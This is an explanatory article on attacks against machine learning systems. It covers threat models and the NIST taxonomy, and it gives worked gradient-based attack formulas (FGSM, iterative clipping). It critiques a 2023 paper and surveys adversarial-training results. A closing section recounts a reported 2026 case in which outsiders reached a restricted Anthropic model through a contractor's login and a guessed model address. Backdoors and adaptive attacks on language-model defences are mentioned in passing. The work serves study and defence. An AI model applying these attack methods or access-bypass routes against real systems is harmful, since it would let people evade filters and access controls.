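# How deployed machine learning systems are attacked, and why research papers often study only subtle inputs

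## The parts of a machine learning system that an attacker can reach

A machine learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Its developers collect data, run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers fit the data, and then deploy the model. These programs filter email, check photographs, recognise faces and answer questions. Some people benefit when such a program fails, and adversarial machine learning studies how they make it fail and what developers can do about it.

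A deployed model is a trained model that people or other programs are using, together with the servers, accounts and data flows around it. Attackers can reach it in several places, and a research paper usually covers only one. Very often that place is the input, and the attack changes a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice. To judge what such a paper leaves out, a reader needs an overview of the whole system and precise terms for describing an attacker.

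### One image classifier, from data to retraining

Suppose an online marketplace forbids the sale of weapons and wants software to check the photographs that sellers upload. Each part of this example is common.

The company first gathers photographs from old listings and the open web, and its staff label each one "weapon" or "permitted". A seller who knows this can upload pictures meant for the training set. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The seller controls only the pictures, because the staff assign the labels. An attacker with a login to the labelling tool could change the labels too.

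The next part is training, which sets the model's weights. A model is a function f(x; θ), where x is the photograph, written as a long list of pixel values, and θ is the list of weights. Training searches for weights that bring the model's outputs close to the staff's labels across the whole collection. Anyone who can tamper with this procedure controls what the model becomes, and Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, consider such an attacker very difficult to defend against. The attacker may get in through an ordinary component, and the NIST catalogue mentions the random number generator and third-party libraries, which are often open source. Companies also increasingly start from a model that someone else has trained, and its supplier may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the photograph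 contains a particular pattern, such as a small yellow square.

Once training ends, the weights sit in a file on the company's servers. A thief who copies the file has the product and can study it. An intruder who can write to the file can alter the model without any training; *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions flipping bits of the weights among the things an unconstrained attacker might do. Getting to the file normally takes ordinary computer crime, such as using a stolen password or breaking in through an unpatched server, and machine learning researchers tend to leave that to other specialists. Papernot and colleagues exclude an attacker's access to the machines that hold the data and the model during training, which they treat as a traditional access-control problem. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the platforms that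 run AI systems to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. This division of labour is sensible, but a reader who treats either work as a full list of ways to attack a deployed model will overlook ordinary break-ins.

The company now connects the model to its website through a serving interface, the program that receives a photograph, runs the model on it and returns an answer. The answer may be a label alone or a label with a confidence score, such as "weapon, 0.93". Every seller with an account can send queries. An attacker may use the answers to rebuild much of the model (model extraction) or to work out whether a particular photograph was in the training set (membership inference). An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service can do so with queries alone, by sending inputs that take unusually long to process and so slow the service for everyone. The NIST catalogue lists this as an energy-latency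 attack.

A seller with a banned knife can also change the photograph itself to get the answer "permitted". An input that an attacker has designed to make a model err is called an adversarial example, whether the change is large or small. The seller might change thousands of pixels by tiny amounts, but wrapping half the knife in a cloth might work as well, since the seller only needs buyers to understand what is on sale. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about malware, where the altered program has to keep its harmful behaviour but the size of the alteration may not matter. The seller doesn't fully control what the model receives, because the site crops, resizes and compresses every upload first. Attackers whose changes must survive such processing have a harder job than attackers who can set the model's input values directly, and Papernot and colleagues classify the two separately.

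A model's output has no effect until software or a person acts on it. Suppose the marketplace blocks a listing when the model's confidence in "weapon" is above 0.9, sends it to a human reviewer when the confidence is between 0.5 and 0.9, and publishes the rest. A seller can benefit by lowering the confidence for a knife from 0.95 to 0.85, even though the label stays correct, because a hurried reviewer may approve the listing. An intruder inside the company's network could bypass the model and change its output before it reaches the listing software.

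Reviewers overturn some decisions, sellers appeal, and buyers report what the system missed. The company adds these corrections to its training data and retrains every week, so someone with only a user account can now influence the training set. Updating a model with data that arrives while it is in use is called online learning. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) warned early on that an attacker can shape how such a model changes, and that gradual attacks of this sort may be hard to detect.

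### What a threat model states

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and it is the standard for judging a defence. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence proposed without one is scarcely a scientific claim, because either no experiment could contradict it or a trivial one would. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, attack success rates also cannot be compared directly across threat models. For example, the rate at which a planted backdoor produces one chosen action measures a different risk from the rate at which a visual patch disrupts a task.

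*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the usual definitions of an attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model's label f(x′) for the attacker's input x′ differs from the true label y, while a targeted attack succeeds only when f(x′) equals y*, a label the attacker chose beforehand. The distinction matters a great deal when there are a thousand labels, but it vanishes when there are two, since the only wrong label for a knife is then "permitted". Attackers also have aims that have little to do with getting one picture through. A rival might want the filter to block honest sellers until the company switches it off, which is loss of service. A thief wants the model, or facts about the people in its training data. Users can also misuse systems that generate text or images by getting round the developer's restrictions to obtain harmful output.

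An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from white-box to black-box access. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and architecture (the layout of its computations) and can compute gradients, which show how much, and in which direction, a slight change to each pixel would move the model's output. The attacker therefore has little need to guess which pixels to alter. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box access, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, or having data that resemble the training set. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

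Carlini and colleagues want defenders to assume the worst case anyway. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a cryptography rule from 1883 that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and no amount of querying reveals it. Adding the same random numbers to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the numbers by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

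An attacker's capability covers which parts of the system they can reach and how much they can do there. For changes to images, papers commonly write the limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference between the original image x and the altered image x′, and ε is a small fixed number. Capability also includes the number of queries the attacker can make. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests protections for AI systems that operate a web browser, allows the attacker up to 10 rounds of queries and doesn't let them carry findings over from one page or defence to another. This attacker knows the defence's prompts and decision rules but has no access to its weights or gradients. A defence that held against this attacker might fail against one with ten thousand rounds.

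The order of moves matters just as much. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can fit the defence to that one attack, and a good result means little. After deployment, the attacker normally moves second and studies a defence that is already in place. An attacker who tailors the attack to the defence is called adaptive, and Carlini and colleagues think tests against any other kind are of very limited use. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) supports this view for language models. It reports defences that offered essentially no protection once the researchers adapted their attacks to them. According to *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), the attacker's advantage grows over time because the attacker revises the attack after each failure, whereas the deployed defence typically stays the same and retains nothing from the attempts. NIST (2026) has also announced a mathematical proof, extending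 the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of continuous monitoring and updating, which give the defender further moves.

### Attacks on training and attacks on a finished model

Later surveys still use a division that Barreno and colleagues drew in 2006. Causative attacks alter the training process through influence over the training data. Exploratory attacks leave training alone and work on the finished model, by probing it or analysing it offline. Most researchers now say "training-time" and "test-time". Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, restated the division as a game between a defender and an attacker, which makes the difference exact. The exploratory game goes like this:

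1. The defender picks a training procedure H.
2. The attacker picks a procedure A_E for producing inputs.
3. The defender draws training data X from a distribution P_T and trains the classifier f = H(X). The attacker's procedure, using whatever the attacker knows of X and f, yields a distribution P_E, and the inputs E that the classifier must handle come from there. The total cost is the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over E, where C is the price of answering f(x) when the true label is y.

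The causative game differs from the exploratory game only in the second step, where the attacker also picks a procedure A_T, which determines P_T. The attacker still chooses E, but now also influences f, which the defender controls in the exploratory game.

The notation also shows why ordinary testing gives little assurance about performance under attack. Many learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that the training data and the later data come from the same distribution (P_T = P_E). Under that assumption, low error on the training data predicts low error on the later data. An attacker can make the distributions differ by changing either one, but a developer who tests on pictures set aside from the original collection measures accuracy only for the case in which no attacker has done so.

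Barreno and colleagues combine this division with two others. An integrity attack lets harmful inputs through, while an availability attack makes the system deny service, usually by blocking legitimate inputs. A targeted attack concerns one particular input, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them. Together, the three divisions give eight classes of attack, though they treat each division as a spectrum. At the marketplace, a seller who plants training pictures so that one particular knife will pass is carrying out a causative, targeted integrity attack. A seller who owns forty knives and edits their pictures until any one of them passes is carrying out an exploratory, indiscriminate integrity attack.

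Some real systems don't fit this scheme neatly. When a company retrains on its own traffic, a single upload can both probe the current model and become a training example for the next one. Backdoor attacks also involve both training and use, since the attacker must control the training data to plant the pattern and a later input to trigger it. The scheme includes only two kinds of violation, integrity and availability, so theft has no category of its own. Papernot and colleagues added confidentiality and privacy in 2016.

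### The NIST taxonomy of March 2025

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by whether the system is predictive, like the marketplace's classifier, or generative, like a chatbot. Within each type, they classify attacks by stage and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. For predictive systems, the stages are training and deployment, and the goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, which includes learning a model's weights or architecture as well as its training data. For generative systems, misuse is a further goal. The attacker's knowledge is white-box, gray-box or black-box, as above.

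The list of capabilities for predictive systems has six entries, one of which, the label limit, is a restriction on the attacker.

| Capability | Meaning | At the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or modifies training examples | A seller uploads pictures that staff will later label |
| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | A supplier delivers a model with a backdoor |
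| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs to the finished model | A seller edits the photograph of a knife |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels of training examples | Staff label every picture themselves |
| Source code control | The attacker modifies the learning code or its libraries | A stranger slips a change into an open-source library |
| Query access | The attacker sends inputs and receives labels or confidences | A seller uses an ordinary account |

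These terms let a reader classify a paper quickly. A study of subtle changes to photographs, made with full knowledge of the model, covers only the combination of deployment stage, integrity violation, testing data control and white-box knowledge. Some attacks fall outside the terms altogether. For example, NIST treats the use of a stolen password to open the weights file as a matter of traditional cybersecurity.

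A successor went out for public comment in November 2026, and the comment period closes on 18 December. NIST (2026) describes it as a draft focused on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions as well as giving answers. The draft keeps the same dimensions and adds an index of attacks on these systems.

### The same defence under two threat models

Suppose the marketplace keeps its model's weights on its own servers, returns only "accepted" or "rejected", and allows each account ten uploads a day. It hires testers who know nothing about the model and gives each of them one account for one day. None of them gets a knife accepted, so the defence looks sound against an attacker with the same limits.

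The following spring the company builds the same classifier into its phone app, so that sellers learn at once whether a picture will pass. Companies compress models from their data centres to run on smartphones, and Papernot and colleagues note that reverse engineering may then give an attacker white-box access. An attacker who has recovered the weights can run the model as often as they like and use gradients to find a picture that passes. The limit of ten uploads still works as designed, but it doesn't stop this attack, which needs only one upload.

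Whether this counts as breaking the defence depends on what the company promised. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack must stay within the defence's stated threat model. If the claim is that a defence withstands changes with an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) of up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds under some other measure is useful research and may show that the defence has little practical value, but it does not refute the claim. By that rule, the testers' result still holds for a seller with one account, ten uploads and no copy of the weights. The company's mistake was to keep relying on that result after the app changed what a seller could know.

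## A paper that studies only subtle changes to images

Harshith, Gill and Jothimani (2023), in *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks*, fool an image classifier with changes that most people would hardly notice. Their paper is short and uses standard methods, so it is a fair example of how such work sets its limits. Their scope statement, which sets out the attacks they study and those they leave out, comes late, at the start of the discussion of defences. In it, they note that an adversary may also try to get into the model's deployment, or may feed malicious inputs to a model that learns online, as users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. They then restrict themselves to attackers who use "the types of subtle adversarial techniques shown thus far", and don't return to the other two routes.

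They give no reason for the restriction. Good reasons exist, but to weigh them a reader needs to know how the attacks work.

### One step along the gradient

All three of the paper's methods start from a photograph X and a loss J(X, y), which training reduces by changing the model's weights. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, J(X, y) is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of label y, so it is large when that probability is low. An attacker with white-box access keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

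The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, does this in a single step:

X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇_X J(X, y_true))

1. The attacker runs the model on X and computes the cost for the true label.
2. Backpropagation, the same procedure that supplies gradients during training, gives the gradient of that cost for every pixel value.
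3. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
4. The attacker multiplies these signs by ε and adds the result to the photograph.

No pixel value changes by more than ε. This limit uses the L∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry. Because the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can change every pixel by the full ε at once. If the loss is close to linear around X, this is the best choice, and the attacker needs only the signs of the gradient entries, not their sizes.

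A small linear model shows why the result can be so large. Suppose the model's score is the sum of 1,000 features, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each feature by ε = 0.1. The attacker adds 0.1 where the weight is positive and subtracts 0.1 where it is negative. Each change then raises the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, for a total of 1.0. If the signs of the changes were random, most of their effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. If the score has to move by 0.5 to change the label, the attacker achieves twice the change needed, while random noise would have to move the score by about 16 standard deviations.

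The worst-case movement is εmn for n features with an average weight size of m, so it grows in proportion to n, while the random movement grows only with √n. The attacker's advantage over noise is therefore about 32-fold in this example. For weights of equal size, it would be about 55-fold for a tiny colour image with 3,072 pixel values and nearly 390-fold for an image with 150,528, a common input size.

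Goodfellow and colleagues tested the effect on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, with ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on that last step. It tested the step directly and found that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The method still works on deep networks, so it needs another explanation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric one in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimated the dimension of the set of images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a single class, such as "cat".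 It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while natural photographs of a class vary along only 10 to 20 dimensions. A set with so many dimensions passes close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Their evidence is a simplified model and a correlation across 18 networks, in which networks with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool.

### Many small steps and a clamp

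If the gradient changes along the way, an attacker does better to take a small step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Harshith and colleagues call this the iterative non-targeted method. It needs a rule to stop the small steps from adding up to a visible change, and that rule is the clamp. The formula printed in their paper is garbled. The standard one comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, and applies to each pixel value separately, on the usual scale from 0 to 255:

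Clip(X′) = min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}

Here X is the original value and X′ is the altered one. With ε = 8, a pixel that started at 100 has to stay between 92 and 108, so the clamp lowers 111 to 108. The ε limit alone would let a pixel that started at 250 go up to 258, but the maximum brightness is 255, so the clamp stops it there.

The attack begins with X₀ = X and repeats

X_{N+1} = Clip(X_N + α · sign(∇_X J(X_N, y_true)))

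where α is the step size. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which comes to ten steps for ε = 8. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, notes that this procedure is equivalent to projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation method. Later papers mostly use that name.

Pushing the model away from the right answer can give dull results when there are a thousand classes, such as one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. The iterative targeted method picks the wrong answer in advance:

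X_{N+1} = Clip(X_N − α · sign(∇_X J(X_N, y_target)))

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants a low loss for the chosen label. Kurakin and colleagues chose the class to which the model gave the lowest probability for the original photograph. Their paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), reports that repeated steps of this kind produce images that the model misclassifies more than 99% of the time. Harshith and colleagues chose the target class at random.

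### Twenty images per setting

The experiment used Inception v3, a Google network already trained on the ImageNet collection to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Harshith and colleagues ran the three methods over a range of ε with α fixed at 1. The iterative methods are slow, so the researchers used only 20 random images at each value of ε.

They then counted how often the model's first answer for the altered image matched its first answer for the original (top-1 accuracy), and how often that original answer was still among the first five (top-5 accuracy). "Accuracy" is an odd word for this, since the true labels aren't used. If the model got the original image wrong, giving the same wrong answer for the altered image still counts as a success.

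At ε = 0.05 the model misclassified a convertible as a crayfish, and at ε = 0.02 it misclassified Granny Smith apples as a cello. One example is enough to show that such images exist, so 20 are more than enough.

Twenty images are too few to compare the methods reliably, because each image changes the success rate by five percentage points. If an attack changes the answer on 15 of the 20 images, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 51% to 91%. The authors expected the targeted attack to reduce top-5 accuracy faster, since a random target is usually far from the original class, but they report that the two iterative attacks performed similarly. A sample this small could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points, so their expectation may still be right.

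Kurakin and colleagues had already attacked the same network with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at every setting, which brings the margin of error below half a percentage point. The fast method halved top-1 accuracy at ε = 2 (on a scale from 0 to 255), the smallest value they tried. Larger values reduced accuracy little further until ε = 32, after which it fell towards zero, but by then the noise was also making the images unrecognizable to people. Their iterative attacks used finer perturbations, and the least-likely-class version fooled the model on most images at fairly small ε. Harshith and colleagues also conclude that the fast method is cruder and the iterative ones subtler, but the earlier experiment is much stronger evidence for this.

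The paper's settings for the iterative attack are also puzzling. If α and ε are in the same units, a step of 1 overshoots the limit of 0.05 at practically every pixel, and the clamp pulls each pixel back to the edge of its allowed range. The first iteration would then produce the same image as the fast method, and later iterations could only flip pixels from one edge of the range to the other. The iterative attack could not be gentler on individual pixels than the fast method, yet the paper reports gentleness as its advantage. The two numbers may be scaled differently, but the paper gives no scale for its pixel values, so a reader can't tell whether they are or how large a change ε = 0.05 is.

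### Grounds for a narrow scope

The best scientific reason to study only small changes is that they isolate one mechanism. Suppose a photograph of a knife half wrapped in cloth gets past a weapons filter. The training set may have lacked wrapped knives, or the visible part may look like something else. But if the filter catches one photograph of a knife and misses a copy whose pixels differ by at most a few brightness levels, and a person sees the same knife in both, neither explanation applies. The fault has to lie in how the model responds to pixel values, and researchers can change the architecture or the training procedure to see whether it goes away.

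Convenience is another reason for the narrow focus. In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) limit their survey to object recognition, noting that most publications study it and that its examples are easier to understand. They also point out that the requirement for small changes is fairly recent. Earlier research on spam filters let the attacker rewrite every character of an email, and they consider large and small changes equally important for security.

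Small changes also make success easy to measure. If the change can't affect what the picture shows, the original label still applies, and a computer can score thousands of attacked images without anyone looking at them. That assumption holds for easily fooled models but not for the best ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their strongest model (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). They estimate that about 10% of the attacked test images no longer fit their labels. One picture labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to people either. A benchmark that keeps the old label counts such an image as the model's mistake.

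The remaining justification is that white-box access gives a worst case. A model that withstands every change of size ε from an attacker who has the weights will also withstand them from an attacker with less access. Salvatore and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of test images for which no successful change within the limit exists. But nobody can search all the possible changes, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack may lower. Testing with only the fast method, which tries one change per image, gives a very loose bound.

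### Whether transferability closes the gap

Harshith and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. They call this situation the most dangerous but also the least likely where security practices are effective, and they don't use the worst-case argument to justify assuming it. To connect their results to ordinary deployments, they appeal to transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, and write that it makes their conclusions applicable to black-box models.

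Harshith and colleagues attacked one network and never tried the images on a second. Some adversarial examples transfer between networks, so a black-box attack is possible, but that doesn't show how many of these images would fool a different classifier, or whether the iterative methods would still look better there. The error rate can fall sharply. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, a network erred on 89.4% of the examples made for it and 40.9% of those made for another. An attacker who wants to train a stand-in for the target also needs similar training data and some idea of the target's architecture, as Harshith and colleagues note.

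Kurakin and colleagues made the same white-box assumption, but they did so because they wanted to use a single Inception v3 model throughout and avoid training another of similar quality. They too expected transferability to extend their results to attackers without access to the model, but said they had not studied this in detail for photographed images. They offered one demonstration, using a phone app.

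The assumption also fits poorly with the scope statement. If a company keeps its weights on its own servers, an attacker usually has to break into the deployment to get them. The paper sets aside that route, yet the experiment assumes the attacker already has the weights. Some companies build their products on models whose weights anyone can download, such as Inception v3, or ship the model inside a phone app, as the marketplace does. A white-box attack on those companies needs no break-in, so "least likely" is the wrong description.

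The experiment would be better justified by the worst-case rule of Carlini and colleagues, which makes the attacker's full knowledge a deliberate test condition, regardless of how likely it is. The results would then support conclusions about what a defender has to withstand, but not about how often real attackers succeed.

### Defences against small changes in 2026

Harshith and colleagues divide defences into reactive and proactive ones. A reactive defence might be a second model that screens inputs before they reach the first, which means running two large models and sometimes rejecting legitimate pictures. The proactive defences they describe include adversarial training and several ways of hiding information from the attacker, such as gradient masking, which makes the model's gradients less useful. Their picture of the field is older than the paper's date suggests. The web pages in the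 reference list were accessed in December 2017, and the list omits the best-known adversarial training work, published by Aleksander Madry and colleagues in 2018. They are still right on the main point, however. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the competitive models on the standard leaderboard all rely on adversarial training.

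The idea is to attack the model while it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of two costs, one for the original image and one for its fast-gradient-sign version. Its error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2%, as the linear example would lead one to expect. The current form solves a nested problem:

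min over θ of Σ max over x′ of J(f(x′; θ), y), with no pixel value of x′ more than ε from x

For each training image, the inner part uses the iterative method, typically for ten steps, to look for the most damaging x′ within the limit. The outer part then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the x′ it found. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Recent versions also use very large numbers of artificial images, and Bartoldson and colleagues' best model used 300 million.

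The RobustBench leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and records lower scores when someone finds a stronger attack. Its main table uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes. The table below gives RobustBench's figures as of April 2026 and adds two results from Huang and colleagues.

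| Model | Test | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| Best CIFAR-100 entry, 2023 | CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
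| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 76.30% | 56.42% |

So an attacker who has the weights still defeats the best CIFAR-10 model on about a quarter of the test images, even though the problem has only ten classes and researchers have used the same limit on how much an image may change for years. Progress has been slow lately. The top entry dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June.

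Several scores on the leaderboard have fallen after closer testing. MeanSparse, an addition to already trained networks that damps small variations in their internal signals, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. The score fell to 73.10% when evaluators replaced the added component with a smoother approximation to compute gradients. Another entry dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators attacked it with examples made for the model it was based on, so transferability exposed a weakness that a direct attack had missed. The highest ImageNet score listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is 62.12%, for another MeanSparse model. That score also comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may be too high as well.

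Defences of other kinds have done worse under adaptive tests. One approach passes each input through a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. Huang and colleagues cite adaptive attacks that exploit this method's randomness. They also re-tested a 2025 defence that makes random choices each time it is used. Its robust accuracy dropped substantially under an attack that accounts for the randomness. RobustBench excludes defences of this type because adaptive attacks so often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of computation. Certified defences have a mathematical guarantee for changes up to a given size, but many are slow to run or do worse than adversarial training in practice.

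Adversarial training reduces a model's accuracy even when nobody attacks it. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that none matched the best ordinary model on unaltered images. Robust models that could be compared with an ordinary model of the same architecture were, on average, 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. A company that faces few attacks could reasonably decide that this loss outweighs the protection.

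More computing power alone probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to models of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, about where people score on the same attacked images. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues reported that even the most robust networks still confidently assigned a far larger set of images to a class than a person would.

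These figures measure resistance to the changes the models trained against, which may not extend to other changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, put no limit on the size of the change and laid coloured geometric patterns over photographs. People recognised more than 93% of the pictures at every strength tested. Networks that had trained on some of these patterns handled new shapes better, but not new colours.

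## Getting into the deployment: the Claude Mythos Preview incident of April 2026

Harshith and colleagues mention attackers who get into a model's deployment but don't consider them further. In April 2026, a few outsiders reportedly got into the deployment of Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most closely restricted AI models of the time, without needing any machine learning technique.

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic language model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the model found thousands of unknown flaws in testing, across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but did not offer it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access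 to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything comparable.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it.

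### Which parts of the story have evidence behind them

Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, and on documentation that its reporters viewed. The documentation included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos on the day Bloomberg watched, but the evidence for how the group got in is weaker because it comes from the anonymous person.

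Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, a post on a technology discussion site, quotes the explanation. The group meets in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, and looks for information about unreleased models, partly by using bots to search unsecured websites. The person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and so already had permission to use some of the company's models and software. The group then made an educated guess about Mythos's online location, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, a startup that does training work for several AI developers, had exposed details of that format.

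Bloomberg's source therefore seems to have been the contractor, who would know how the group got in but also had a reason to make its conduct look harmless. The source said the group had sent Mythos no cybersecurity prompts and had kept to tasks like building simple websites to avoid detection. The source also claimed the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. Outsiders can't check either statement without the service's logs.

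Anthropic confirmed much less. It told the news agency AFP that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the environment of one of the outside vendors that help with model development (Free Malaysia Today, *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model*, 2026). It told CBS that it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems (CBS News, *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Announcing an investigation does not confirm that the access took place. VKTR, a technology site, noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the users got in, whether it had shut them out, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still described the group as having access, citing Bloomberg.

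Later accounts give different dates. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* (2026) puts the launch on 10 April. The Next Web's date of 7 April is more likely, since Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* also puts the announcement two weeks before the investigation. AFP dates Anthropic's statement to Tuesday 21 April and CBS dates it to Wednesday 22 April, possibly because the company answered the two outlets on different days.

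Mercor's role matters more because it affects what kind of attack this was. Breached.company reported in its headline that the group entered through "Mercor's Backdoor", whereas The Next Web explained the guess without mentioning Mercor. According to the passages from Bloomberg, the group learned Anthropic's naming conventions from the Mercor breach and got a working login from the contractor. The naming conventions alone would not have let anyone in. Bloomberg withheld the name of the contractor's employer, so its report leaves open whether Mercor had any further role. Alger (2026) quotes a simpler account from Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, a software security firm, who said that the users had reportedly just changed a model name. This could be the same act, since many services receive all requests at one address and read the name of the wanted model from the request.

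Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, of illicit distillation (training a model on another's outputs without permission), involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. This fits the group's claim to have done nothing harmful but only weakly supports it, because the report presents a selection of notable cases and concerns malicious use, which need not include curious outsiders making websites.

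### A failed permission check

When a request arrives, a service that offers several models must first check whether user u may use model m. The result, a(u, m), is 1 if the user may and 0 if not. The service computes the model's output f(x; θ) for the input x only if the result is 1. If Bloomberg's source is right, the check returned 1 for the contractor and Mythos, although nobody at Anthropic had intended it to.

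Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who a user is, from authorisation, which determines what that user may do. The contractor's login was genuine, so authentication worked, but authorisation seems to have been too broad, a common fault in ordinary web software. If Mythos had kept its own list of permitted accounts, correctly guessing its address would have produced only an error message. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach "just required a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

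David Lindner, security chief at the software security firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. For example, if each of 2,000 people has a 0.1% chance of passing on access in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. However, the reported route ran through a contractor who evaluated models, not through a Glasswing partner, so a shorter list of partners might have made no difference. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but this is a guess.

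The researchers who attacked Inception v3 assumed that an attacker could submit images, and measured how much damage a carefully chosen image could do. The Mythos group did not need to choose its inputs carefully. By its own account it asked for simple websites, and nothing suggests that the model handled those requests wrongly. A model with perfect robust accuracy would have been just as useful to the group. In the NIST taxonomy, query access is a capability that an attacker uses to reach some other goal. In this incident, access was itself the goal, because Anthropic's plan depended on limiting who could query Mythos. A threat model that assumes the attacker can already submit inputs therefore leaves out this kind of attack.

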